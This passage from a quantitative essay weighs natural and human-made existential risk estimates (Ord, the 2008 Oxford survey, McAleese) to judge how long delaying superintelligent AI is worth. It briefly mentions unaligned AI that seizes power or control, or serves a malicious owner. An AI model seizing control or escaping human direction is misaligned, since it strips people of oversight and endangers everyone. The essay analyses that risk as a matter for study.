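| Event | Average interval | Chance per century |
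|---|---|---|
| Asteroid at least 1 km across | 500,000 years | 1 in 5,000 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km across | 6 million years | 1 in 60,000 |
| Eruption of over 1,000 km³, older estimate | 1.1 million years | 1 in 11,000 |
| Eruption of over 1,000 km³, 2018 estimate | 17,000 years | 1 in 170 |
| Flood basalt (a vast, prolonged lava flow) | 32 million years | 1 in 320,000 |
| Nearby supernova | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million |
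| Nearby gamma-ray burst | 170 million years | 1 in 1.7 million |

The asteroid figures are long-run averages, but astronomers can better estimate the risk for the coming century by tracking individual asteroids. *The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years* (Fuentes-Muñoz, Scheeres and colleagues, 2023) estimates that there are 962 kilometre-sized near-Earth objects, of which about 95% have been catalogued. None of the known objects threatens the Earth in the next hundred years, and most have orbits that rule out an impact for a thousand. The remaining risk this century comes mainly from the undiscovered 5%, so the estimate falls from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 100,000. *NEOWISE Observations of Near-Earth Objects* (2011) gives a longer average interval between impacts, 700,000 years, which would lower the risk to 1 in 140,000. Ord's estimate of 1 in 120,000, cited in *Extinction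 of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), lies between the two.

Surveys continue to find smaller objects. The European Space Agency's *Newsletter November 2026* counts 42,832 known near-Earth asteroids, including 2,301 discovered since the start of the year. The 2,195 on the agency's risk list have some chance of hitting the Earth, usually a very low one. The new Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile found over 11,000 asteroids in two months, according to Mesazhi's *Zbulohen 11 mijë asteroide*, an Albanian news report. Only 33 were near the Earth, and none was a threat.

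Volcanoes are harder to assess. The 2018 estimate of one super-eruption every 17,000 years corresponds to 5.9 in 100,000 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say this exceeds their highest bound of 6.9 in 100,000, but it is slightly lower. It is about five times the 1 in 87,000 bound. Most such eruptions can't have come close to ending humanity, however. If they happen that often, about twelve have occurred since *Homo sapiens* appeared, and the 1 in 87,000 bound implies that each had at most about a 20% chance of causing extinction. The Toba eruption in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago, was among the largest of the past two million years, yet communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that volcanologists doubt any single eruption could cause human extinction.

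For supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give an interval of 250 to 500 million years, longer than those in the table. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, covers more exotic cosmic events that would sterilise the whole planet. If these were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, so Tegmark and Bostrom conclude that such events happen at most about once per billion years.

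Even if every impact by an asteroid over 5 km, flood basalt, nearby supernova and gamma-ray burst killed everyone, their combined rate would be about 1 in 4.7 million a year, roughly a fiftieth of the 1 in 87,000 bound. The bound therefore allows for a higher risk from natural pandemics and unidentified hazards, but it isn't evidence that their risk is that high.

### Why an upper bound is not a best estimate

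The likelihood exp(−*mT*) is highest when *m* is zero and falls steadily as *m* rises. The record can therefore rule out high rates but can't identify a most probable rate above zero. A likelihood of one in ten for a given rate doesn't mean there is a 10% chance that the true rate is higher. Calculating that chance also requires a prior, meaning a view of which rates were plausible before looking at the record.

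A prior that treats all rates as equally plausible leads to an average estimate of 1/*T*, or 1 in 200,000 a year. One that spreads belief evenly across orders of magnitude, from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000, leads to about 1 in 1.1 million. Thomas notes that a strong enough prior in favour of high rates could leave someone confident that the rate is above the upper bound. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) uses 1/(3*T*), a standard formula for the rate of an event that has never happened, and gets 1 in 600,000, about a fortieth of the 1 in 14,500 bound.

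Using the bound as the hazard rate in a delay model makes the calculated launch date for AI too early. Suppose that natural hazards were the only danger besides AI, and that the risk from AI started at 20% and fell by 10% a year. Under Binder's formula, a hazard of 1 in 14,500 a year means launching after 57 years, when the AI risk has fallen to 0.07%, while a hazard of 1 in 600,000 means launching after 94 years, when it has fallen to 0.002%. If the lower rate is right, launching after 57 years gives up 37 years of safety work but reduces the overall chance of success by only 0.06 percentage points, because so little AI risk is left at that point.

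### What the record cannot cover

The 200,000-year record contains almost no evidence about nuclear weapons, because they have existed only since 1945. Applying the same test to 81 years of survival gives a one-in-ten bound of 2.8% a year, or 94% per century, which rules out very little. Engineered pathogens have an even shorter history, and the most dangerous ones may not exist yet. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, but acknowledge that this conclusion relies far more on speculation.

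Modern conditions can also worsen natural hazards. For example, air travel could spread a disease that would once have killed only one isolated group. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that natural disease could carry a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of extinction only if modern conditions had made it at least 14 times as dangerous as their highest bound allows.

Baum's main criticism is that the record concerns only extinction and is a poor guide to the risk of a collapse without recovery. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old. Even if none of its collapses had been permanent, that would give a one in ten bound of just 1 in 4,300 a year, and today's global economy is far younger. Solar storms like the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859 were harmless to hunter-gatherers but could now damage power grids and satellites. A small asteroid exploding in the atmosphere could be mistaken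 for a nuclear attack, and Baum counts seven military reactions to such impacts between 1990 and 2018. Smaller asteroids are also much less well mapped than large ones. Astronomers have catalogued only about 30% of those between 100 and 300 metres across, according to Darth Sahara (2026), *Астрономы каталогизировали 40-тысячный околоземный астероид*, a Russian news report.

Using the natural bound as if it covered every danger except AI is therefore a worse mistake than using it as an estimate of natural risk. If the full non-AI hazard were Binder's 0.1% a year, the best wait would be about 30 years, as in his model, with a 96.1% chance of success. An analyst who used 1 in 14,500 instead would wait 57 years and lower that chance to 94.4%, and one who used Baum's 1 in 600,000 would wait 94 years and lower it to 91%.

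## Toby Ord's odds for the next hundred years

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 6 and divided it among eleven causes. Ord, who helped derive the bound on natural extinction, attributes less than a thousandth of that risk to natural hazards. The estimate has also been cited outside philosophy, including by the Australian politician Andrew Leigh in a speech in Melbourne, according to Stern (2023) in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*.

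The breakdown matters more than the total for a delay model, because an analyst can use it to remove AI's share of the risk. The table gives Ord's odds from Aird's (2020) database of published risk estimates, with each converted to a constant annual rate.

| Cause | Chance by 2120 | Equivalent annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
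| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.000000001% |
| **All natural risks** | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 0.105% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
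| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 0.020% |
| **All human-made risks** | 1 in 6 | 0.182% |
| **Total** | 1 in 6 | 0.182% |

Ord leaves natural pandemics out of his total for natural risks because farming, crowding and air travel have changed how diseases arise and spread, so humanity's long survival is weaker evidence about them. His category of other environmental damage includes overpopulation, resource depletion and biodiversity loss. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird lists the risks in the category of other human-made risks as dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments.

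### One person's degrees of belief

The figures are Ord's own degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities, and he based some of them on a short calculation. He explains several in the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He gives even odds that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future, for a 10% risk from AI. For nuclear war, he multiplied a 5% chance of a full-scale war by a 2% chance that such a war would end human potential. The total for natural risks is based on humanity's survival record. He rates the risk from engineered pandemics much higher than the risk from natural ones, mainly because somebody may be trying to kill everyone, while a natural pathogen evolves only to spread.

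Every row covers existential catastrophe, not only extinction, so the chance that nuclear war kills everyone could be much lower than his nuclear figure.

Ord's odds also assume that people will make substantial efforts against these dangers as they grow. He estimated that the total risk would be about twice as high if people carried on as they do now. The hazard in a model of delaying AI therefore depends on how the world behaves during the delay. A world that had agreed to hold back AI for decades would probably take bioweapons seriously too, so Ord's odds may suit it fairly well. They would be too low for a world that had stopped building AI only because a war had destroyed its chip factories.

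Ord asks readers to treat the odds as showing the right order of magnitude, and says each could easily be three times higher or lower. A commenter on Aird's post pointed out that this is roughly the error that comes from rounding to the nearest power of ten. Aird thought even this was surprisingly confident for such a subject, and noted that an estimate of 1 in 30 could be a hundred times too high but not a hundred times too low.

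The numbers can be read more modestly, as a ranking. Stuff, a South African site, describes this as a Bayesian approach, in which the reader compares the probabilities with one another instead of taking each at face value. A ranking may be enough to decide which danger deserves more research, but not how long to wait, since Binder's stopping rule requires the size of the hazard.

### The 2008 conference survey

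The closest predecessor of Ord's table is the informal poll that produced the 19% figure Bostrom cites. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at a global catastrophic risk conference in Oxford on 17–20 July 2008 for their best guesses at the chances of various disasters before 2100. These were the median answers.

| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
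|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Overall | not asked | not asked | 19% |

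The respondents seem to have thought that if AI killed a billion people, it would very likely kill everyone, since they gave both outcomes a 5% chance. They rated extinction from a natural pandemic a hundred times less likely than a billion deaths from one.

Taking AI out of the 19% leaves a 14.7% chance of extinction before 2100, or about 0.17% a year. That is almost twice the rate from Ord's non-AI estimates, even though his cover existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction. The listed dangers other than AI combine to only 11.1%, leaving out nuclear wars because they are already counted among all wars. Part of the gap may come from dangers missing from the list. Respondents suggested several, including totalitarian world government, climate disasters and physics experiments. But the median estimate of total risk need not match the total obtained by combining the median for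 each danger, so the gap doesn't measure the risk from the missing dangers.

Nanotechnology accounts for nearly half of that 11.1%. Twelve years later, Ord grouped it with aliens and dystopias in a category he put at 1 in 50. The figures come from different people, but they show how much an estimate of non-AI risk can depend on which technology worries specialists at the time.

Sandberg and Bostrom recommend taking their survey's results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, but some people may have meant zero by them, which would make the medians too high. They also mention unpacking bias, the tendency to judge a danger more likely when a questionnaire splits it into named parts. They don't state how many people answered, and people who attend a conference on catastrophic risk are probably more worried than other experts. The survey also isn't independent support for Ord,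 because he worked at the same Oxford institute as Sandberg and Bostrom. Aird warns that many of the people in the database had probably seen one another's estimates.

### Taking AI out of the total

To turn Ord's 1 in 6 into a non-AI figure, an analyst can divide the chance of surviving everything by the chance of surviving AI:

1 − (5/6)/(9/10) = 7.4%

(Subtracting 10% from 16.7% gives 6.7%, which is too low because it leaves out non-AI catastrophes in futures that AI would have ruined anyway.) Combining the non-AI rows gives a higher answer. Multiplying the chances of surviving each of them gives

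1 − 0.9999 × 0.9999 × 0.999³ × (29/30)² × 0.98 = 8.7%

where the first two factors are for natural risks and natural pandemics, and the cube covers nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. The constant annual rates are 0.077% for the division and 0.091% for the rows.

Rounding explains the gap. All the rows together, including AI, come to 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6, which Ord could reasonably round to 1 in 6. Any total between 1 in 5.5 and 1 in 6.5 would round the same way, and dividing out AI would give a non-AI risk between 6.0% and 9.1%. The row-by-row figure avoids this problem but still depends on the rounding within each row.

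Both rates are close to Binder's assumed 0.1%. If AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait under his formula is 31 years at 0.091% and 33 years at 0.077%, compared with 30 at his own rate. If every non-AI estimate were three times too low, the hazard would be 0.28% a year and the best wait 20 years; if every one were three times too high, they would be 0.030% and 42 years. One person's guesses about unfamiliar technologies could easily all be too high or all be too low, though the errors might partly cancel.

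The line between AI and non-AI risk is unclear. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists several things that "unaligned AI" might cover, including AI that seizes power, AI that makes catastrophic mistakes while trying to help, and AI that faithfully serves a malicious owner. Ord concentrates on AI that seizes control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow drift into a future run by AI. If he counted an AI-backed dictatorship under dystopian scenarios, the non-AI total includes some AI risk. Counting half of the "other" row as AI risk would lower the non-AI hazard from 0.091% to 0.081% a year.

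Ord's figures may also understate the annual risk in a world without superintelligence. Ord thinks there is a 40% chance that humanity both creates something smarter than itself this century and stays in charge. Delay modellers assume that such a system would remove most other dangers. If Ord allowed for that, his non-AI estimates include futures in which exposure to those dangers ends early, and the annual risk without the AI must be higher than a full century of exposure would imply. Suppose that in half of all futures superintelligence arrives halfway through the century and ends exposure to other dangers, whether through disaster or success. The average exposure is then 75 years, and a total risk of 8.7% implies about 0.12% a year.

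### The rows that supply most of the hazard

Engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other human-made risks make up 96% of Ord's estimate of non-AI risk. Without them, the chance of catastrophe over the century falls from 8.7% to 0.32%, and the annual rate falls to 0.0032%. The best waiting time under Binder's formula would then be 64 years instead of 31. If Ord's full 8.7% estimate is right, waiting 64 years instead of 31 lowers the overall chance of success from 96.3% to 94.3%.

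People can at least argue about the risk from engineered pandemics using a record of outbreaks, laboratory accidents and weapons programmes. The other two rows make up 59% of the non-AI hazard and have much less evidence behind them. Humanity's survival so far limits how large the risk from undiscovered natural dangers can be, but not the risk from dangers that people have yet to invent. Ord said in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues that people found many of the known threats only in the last hundred years, and that he saw no particular sign of the list running out. That is a good reason to give unforeseen risks a probability above zero, but it doesn't favour 1 in 30 over 1 in 300.

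Some other estimates for these categories are higher than Ord's, and some are lower. The next table compares his with those of Pamlin and Armstrong, who estimated the chance that each danger would end all human life or cause a collapse without recovery within a hundred years. They published their estimates in a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, and the table takes them from Aird's database.

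| Danger | Ord | Pamlin and Armstrong |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Other environmental damage | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Unforeseen or uncertain dangers | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Nanotechnology | part of a 2% row | 0.01% |

Pamlin and Armstrong's uncertain dangers include physics experiments and the search for extraterrestrial life, which Ord would put under "other", so the third row is only a loose comparison. Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, combined community forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus with his own and others' guesses. He found that AI had about the same relative importance as in Ord's estimates, but that climate change, synthetic biology and "other" dangers each had about a third as much as Ord gave them.

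Ord's climate figure is small because most of the ways warming could end civilisation look unlikely. Burning all the fossil fuel that people are confident they can extract would warm the planet by 9–13°C by 2300 in the leading models, which would be a disaster. But carbon dioxide alone apparently can't boil the oceans away. Scientists are less sure about a "moist greenhouse", which might add 40°C, though emissions probably can't cause that either. Ord thinks the greater danger is that climate change raises other risks. He guessed that removing the problem altogether would lower total existential risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, because it would ease international tension and free people to work on other dangers. Adding this to the hazard would count it twice, since the rows for war, pandemics and AI already include it.

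He applied the same reasoning to war between great powers. Avoiding such a war might remove about a tenth of all existential risk, or 1.7 percentage points. Much of that reduction may be in AI risk, the largest of his estimates. A war during a delay could therefore add more risk by prompting a reckless AI launch than by killing everyone directly. Binder's model leaves out this kind of political shock.

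The row for environmental damage looks weaker. Ord gives it the same odds as nuclear war, which Aird suspected was too high. Ord's own research gives some support to this doubt, since it indicates that losing every pollinator on Earth would reduce global crop production by only 3–8%. However, removing the row would change the hazard by only about 1%.

The speculative rows raise another problem because some of their dangers may come later if people hold AI back. If molecular nanotechnology would take a century without AIs doing the research and a decade with them, pausing AI would postpone most of its danger too. Some dangers, such as hostile aliens, might also remain after an aligned AI arrives, so they shouldn't count against waiting.

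### Why the average is not today's rate

Ord expects the risk to change during the century. In *The Precipice* he describes an "ever-increasing level of risk" as humanity's power outgrows its wisdom. He told his interviewers that the risk would either rise or fall because people started dealing with it properly. He puts the chance that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and eventually fulfils its potential at about 1 in 2. At the century's average rate of 0.182% a year, the chance of surviving would fall to 50% after 380 years and keep falling, so his estimate only makes sense if the rate eventually falls far below that.

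The forum commenter who supposed a current hazard of 1% per century was responding to an earlier version of Aschenbrenner's work on growth and existential risk. The commenter argued that most of Ord's total comes from developments Ord expects later in the century, so the total should not be treated as the current hazard. If existing nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate account for four-fifths of the 1%, halting all technological growth would lower the rate only to 0.8% per century, because the weapons and the warming would remain.

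The 1% is an illustrative guess, and it doesn't match Ord's table very well. He puts the combined risk from nuclear war and climate change at 0.2% per century, a quarter of the 0.8% in the commenter's example. The rest of today's danger would have to come from existing laboratories and weapons programmes.

The effect of timing depends on the length of the wait. In the table below, the flat path keeps the hazard at Ord's non-AI average. The two rising paths start at the commenter's 0.01% a year and give the same total risk over a century, 8.7%. One rises linearly, and the other doubles about every twenty years. The last column gives the best launch date under Binder's condition, again with an AI risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year.

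| Path of the non-AI hazard | Rate at start | Rate after 100 years | Chance of catastrophe in a 10-year delay | In a 50-year delay | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.091% | 0.091% | 0.91% | 4.5% | 31 years |
| Straight-line rise | 0.010% | 0.172% | 0.18% | 2.5% | 34 years |
| Doubling every 20 years | 0.010% | 0.33% | 0.12% | 1.3% | 39 years |

A ten-year delay adds five to eight times less non-AI risk if that risk is concentrated late in the century. If non-AI risk is constant over the century and AI risk is 20%, Ord's own figure for the transition, ten years of safety work must bring the AI risk below 19.3% for the delay to reduce total risk. If non-AI risk instead rises in a straight line, the AI risk need only fall below 19.9%. Someone who uses the century average to argue against a short pause may therefore be overstating the risk it adds several times over.

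The best launch date moves much less, by three to eight years. At the new date in Binder's model, the hazard is about 0.065% a year on the straight-line path and 0.039% on the doubling path. The doubling-path hazard is less than half the flat rate, but AI risk falls by 10% a year, so it takes only about eight more years of safety work to reach the lower AI risk at which launching becomes best. The small shift depends on the assumed speed of safety research. If AI risk fell more slowly, the best date would be later, when the hazard on the rising paths is higher than the flat rate.

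The risk could also come early. If half of the century's non-AI risk fell in the first twenty years, the annual rate in those years would be 0.23%, and a ten-year delay would carry a 2.3% chance of catastrophe. Engineered pandemics are the most likely reason, since the tools for making them are spreading now and defences such as cleaner indoor air may take decades to build. Ord's odds are for the whole century, so they don't show how the risk is spread across it.

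### What Ord changed in 2024

In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord went through four of the book's risks. He gave no new odds because, he explained, the old ones were mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten and none of the risks had changed by that much.

Ord judged that climate risk had fallen. Emissions were heading for a path between the lower two of the four standard scenarios, well below the worst one, which many of the direst predictions assume. Climate scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. For forty years the likely range had been 1.5–4.5°C, with about a 1 in 6 chance of more warming than that, which accounted for much of the existential risk. The new range was 2.5–4°C, with a 95% chance of less than 5°C. A reader replied that scientists now expected worse damage at any given temperature, and Ord conceded that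 "mixed" might be a better summary.

Nuclear risk had risen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, and the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026 and could not be renewed. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace, had left the field. Ord's original odds were low partly because he knew of no scientific pathway from a war with existing arsenals to human extinction, but he now expected the arsenals to grow.

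Ord saw large changes in pandemic risk in both directions. Covid-19 exposed weak institutions and led to little new spending on pandemic defence, and risky research on pathogens continued much as before. But several vaccines were ready within a year, when the previous record was ten years. AI was speeding up biology in general, and language models might help people who want to build biological weapons. Ord also called the picture for AI mixed, because companies were racing harder but governments were giving it far more attention.

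The revisions hardly affect the non-AI hazard. If nuclear risk doubled and climate risk halved, the rate would stay at about 0.09% a year, and a tenfold rise in nuclear risk would take it only to 0.10%. One commenter under Ord's text estimated that extinction from supervolcanoes was about 15 million times less likely than the existential risk he attributed to Ord, and that extinction from nuclear war was almost a million times less likely. Another objected that such estimates were too low to allow for the possibility that the model behind them is wrong. Deleting the supervolcano and nuclear war rows would still leave the hazard at 0.09%. Ord did not revisit unforeseen risks or other human-made risks, which together make up more than half of the figure that a delay model would take from his table.

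## McAleese's calculation of what a one-year delay costs

In 2022 McAleese used Ord's risk estimates to calculate whether delaying superintelligent AI by one year would remove more risk than it adds. He estimated that a year of extra safety research would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point, while other dangers would add 0.003 points. He left engineered pandemics and Ord's other large non-AI risks out of the 0.003 figure because he classed them as transition risks. Including them cuts the ratio of risk removed to risk added from roughly 300 to about 11.

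### Two guesses about AI

McAleese first estimated the chance that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe. He thought Ord's estimate of 10% was too low for this purpose, because Ord assumed that people would work hard on the problem before such a system arrived. McAleese thought the risk might be 90% or higher with no safety work. Researchers had done a limited amount by 2022, so he chose 50% and called it very uncertain.

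McAleese then guessed that each year of research would lower this risk by about one percentage point. He expected progress to slow as researchers used up the easy discoveries. He also expected more researchers to join, and their work to become more relevant as existing AI came to resemble the first superintelligent system. He supposed these effects would roughly cancel out, so the risk would fall at a constant rate and nearly vanish after fifty years. The fifty-year and one-point figures express the same guess, so neither is evidence for the other.

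McAleese defended such rough inputs by arguing that existential risks differ by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough to compare them. That is reasonable when one side of the comparison is 300 times larger than the other, but much less reassuring when it is 11 times larger.

### How the other dangers come to 0.003% a year

McAleese estimated the risk of waiting by adding up Ord's probabilities for the dangers that he thought accumulate with time, namely nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural threats, including pandemics. The total is 0.32% per century, or 0.0032% a year.

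On his numbers, hurrying makes sense only if the other dangers add more than about one point a year. (At a 50% AI risk, the factor *p* in Binder's formula halves the cost of the first year and doubles the margin.)

McAleese concluded that humanity could delay superintelligent AI for 1,000 years without accumulating much state risk. At 0.0032% a year, a thousand years adds about 3%, nearly as much as the chance Ord gives of an engineered pandemic causing an existential catastrophe this century. If AI risk fell to almost nothing in fifty years, the other 950 years would add most of that 3% without making AI any safer. The claim is best read as an illustration of how slowly state risk builds up on Ord's numbers. It also assumes that nuclear weapons and a damaged climate will be no more dangerous in the year 2900 than they are now.

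### The 8% outside the yearly figure

The remaining risks are engineered pandemics, unforeseen human-made risks and other human-made risks, which make up most of Ord's non-AI total. McAleese combined them into a chance of about 8% (8.4% before rounding), close to Ord's 10% for AI. He therefore thought the case for delay was less clear than it seemed from the 300-fold margin. If the other transition risks were larger than AI risk, or growing, hastening AI might lower the total risk. He also wrote that these risks would probably make it unwise to wait hundreds or thousands of years.

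McAleese considered the 8% but never converted it into risk per year of delay, the unit of his main comparison. Spread evenly over a hundred years, it comes to 0.088% a year, and adding the state risks gives the 0.091% that all of Ord's non-AI odds imply. With McAleese's estimate of a one-point gain, a year of delay still removes about 11 times as much risk as it adds. If that estimate were ten times too high, which is within the error he allowed, the gain and the cost would be almost equal.

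At a hazard of 0.091% a year, a thousand-year delay carries a 60% chance of catastrophe, compared with 3% from the state risks alone. Whether the risk can legitimately be spread over the years like this depends on what kind of danger these technologies pose.

### Biotechnology as a single hurdle

Suppose that advanced biotechnology is dangerous mainly when it arrives, because for a while people can make terrible pathogens but can't yet detect or treat them. Humanity would go through this dangerous period once, with or without an aligned AI's help.

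A one-year delay then adds no risk in most years. If the hurdle comes in year 20, putting off AI from year 5 to year 15 adds no risk, nor does putting it off from year 25 to year 35. Only a delay that crosses year 20 adds risk, and it adds the hurdle's full risk at once. *State vs. step risk* concludes more generally that transition risks give no standing reason to postpone or hurry a transition.

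But nobody knows when the hurdle will come. If it carries Ord's 1 in 30 risk and is equally likely to come in any year of the century, each year of delay has a 1 in 100 chance of including it, which adds an expected 0.033 percentage points of risk. A constant hazard rate with the same total risk gives 0.034% a year. Classing biotechnology as a transition risk therefore keeps it out of the yearly figure only if there is also some reason to think the hurdle falls outside the delay.

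### Biotechnology as a continuing exposure

The other view is that the danger lasts as long as the tools exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat the hazard rate as dependent on the state of technology, and give a widespread ability to engineer pathogens as an example of what makes a state risky. Each extra year in that state adds risk, although quarantines and early detection can lower the hazard rate if people maintain them.

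People got through the step of inventing nuclear weapons, but the weapons remained, and McAleese himself counts nuclear war as a state risk. His description of synthetic biology suggests that it would also remain dangerous after it arrives. He worries that it could let anyone cause an existential catastrophe, and that preventing this might take universal surveillance or far better global coordination. He does describe a high level of state risk when he imagines superintelligent AI that anyone could build on a personal computer.

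Biotechnology probably belongs in both classes. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use knowledge of how to make viruses as an example of state risk and a frontier virology lab as an example of transition risk. Stopping new experiments during an AI delay would eliminate the danger that comes only from those experiments, but not the danger from what people already know.

The table shows how the choice affects the risk from engineered pandemics during a delay. Every row uses Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for the century. The twenty-year arrival date is illustrative, and the last column assumes that the yearly rates stay the same after the century ends.

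| How the danger behaves | 10-year delay | 30-year delay | 100-year delay | 1,000-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard from today | 0.34% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 29% |
| Single hurdle in year 20 | 0% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Continuing exposure from year 20 | 0% | 0.42% | 3.3% | 34% |

For a delay of a few decades, a one-time hurdle can be the worst case, because the whole risk arrives at once. It is clearly the mildest case only for very long delays. McAleese's classification therefore supports his thousand-year claim far more than it supports waiting thirty years.

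*State vs. step risk* suggests that most existential risk comes from transitions, because natural risks tend to be state risks, while human-made risks, which are much larger, tend to be transition risks. Nuclear war and climate change are exceptions. In McAleese's classification, state risks make up less than 4% of the non-AI total, but counting engineered pandemics alone as a state risk would raise that share to about 40%.

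### Building AI before the other technologies

If other dangerous technologies are hurdles, that is an argument for building superintelligent AI before they arrive. The world would then face only the AI risk, because an aligned system would help with everything that follows. If AI came last, the world would have to get through synthetic biology, nanotechnology and any other dangerous technologies, and then face the AI risk as well. McAleese calls building AI first the reordering strategy and considers it the strongest argument for accelerating AI.

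His main reply is that hurrying also leaves less time for safety research, which could cancel the benefit or increase the total risk. His own numbers support a stronger reply. In the worst case for delay, humanity must get past all three omitted risks before the AI is built, and the chance of doing so is 91.6%. An AI built at once has a 50% chance of being aligned, so waiting is better if it raises that chance above 0.5/0.916, or 54.6%. If the chance rises by one percentage point a year, this takes less than five years.

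The result depends heavily on the starting risk. If an AI built today carries only a 10% risk, the delay would have to reduce that to 1.7% to justify facing all three hurdles first, which might take decades, if it is possible at all. The reordering strategy therefore appeals most to people who already think AI is fairly safe. It also assumes that the other technologies would arrive during the delay and that aligned AI would get humanity safely past them, though McAleese says only that aligned AI would probably improve the odds.

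McAleese prefers to change the order in which the technologies arrive by holding back those other than AI. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. People could delay AI, advanced nanotechnology and synthetic biology together while funding research on AI safety and biosafety. McAleese acknowledges that this would take a great deal of coordination. Even if coordination failed, he thinks an extra year of AI delay might lower the total risk, because AI is probably the largest transition risk. The size of a risk is a weak reason by itself, because the benefit of a delay depends on how much of the risk a year's work removes.

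One commenter on McAleese's forum post wanted to go further and end all funding for AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology until people had dealt with nuclear weapons, much as a parent might want to see a teenager ride a moped safely before buying a car. McAleese replied that many separate groups can each decide to build a technology, so the most optimistic one can go ahead even if the others disagree. The commenter accepted that this was a huge obstacle. It is also an obstacle to any long delay of AI, although McAleese suggested that slowing AI by a few years or decades might be wise even if wider coordination failed.

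### Whether each year is worth one point

Another commenter objected that McAleese had hardly argued for the straight line, although his whole case depended on it. The commenter said they would be very surprised if lowering the risk from 50% to 49% took about as long as lowering it from 2% to 1%, unless the number of researchers grew exponentially. McAleese answered that he had expected growth in the field to offset diminishing returns, but conceded that he might have underestimated their effect. He later added an exponential curve to his graph.

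Whether the dispute over biotechnology affects the best launch date depends on the shape of the AI risk curve. If the risk falls in a straight line, the dispute has no effect. Each year of delay removes one percentage point of AI risk until none is left, which is more than any hazard below 1% a year can add. The best wait is therefore fifty years whether the annual non-AI risk is 0.0032% or 0.091%, though the higher rate raises the chance of catastrophe during the wait from 0.16% to 4.5%.

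Now suppose that each year removes 2% of the remaining AI risk, which also comes to about one percentage point in the first year. Reducing the risk from 50% to 49% still takes a year, but reducing it from 2% to 1% takes 35 years. Binder's formula gives a best wait of 287 years if only the state risks count and 122 years if all of Ord's non-AI risk counts. If the higher hazard is correct, waiting 287 years would give a 76.8% chance of success, compared with 85.6% for waiting 122 years.

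Delay might also make AI more dangerous. McAleese worried about a hardware overhang, in which chips become so cheap and powerful during the wait that many small teams can afford to build a superintelligence. More teams would make the race more intense, and some would have no money for safety staff. This would offset part of the gain from each year of delay, so he suggested slowing chip progress too. But he also thought a longer wait might allow genetically enhanced people to manage the transition more wisely. A commenter pointed out that such people might have different values or subjugate everyone else, and McAleese agreed that he had not given enough weight to the drawbacks.

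### Whether aligned AI would end the other risks

The commenter who disputed the straight line also asked why aligned AI would reduce every other risk to zero. McAleese replied that this is true almost by definition, since an aligned AI would not itself be a danger and a superintelligent one would be powerful enough to reduce the other risks. But governments might not let an AI that could prevent a pandemic do so.

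Another commenter thought that the arrival of an aligned AI could start a war, because governments whose interests conflicted with the AI's would have a strong incentive to attack it, especially if it were only moderately smarter than people and might lose. McAleese agreed that the risk of conflict could be higher just before or after the first superintelligence. This danger exists whenever the AI is launched, so it belongs in the 50% risk at launch, not in the yearly risk of waiting. A year of alignment research would do little to reduce it. If it makes up a large part of the risk at launch, a delay would also have to be used for diplomacy to lower that risk by anything like one percentage point a year.

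## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

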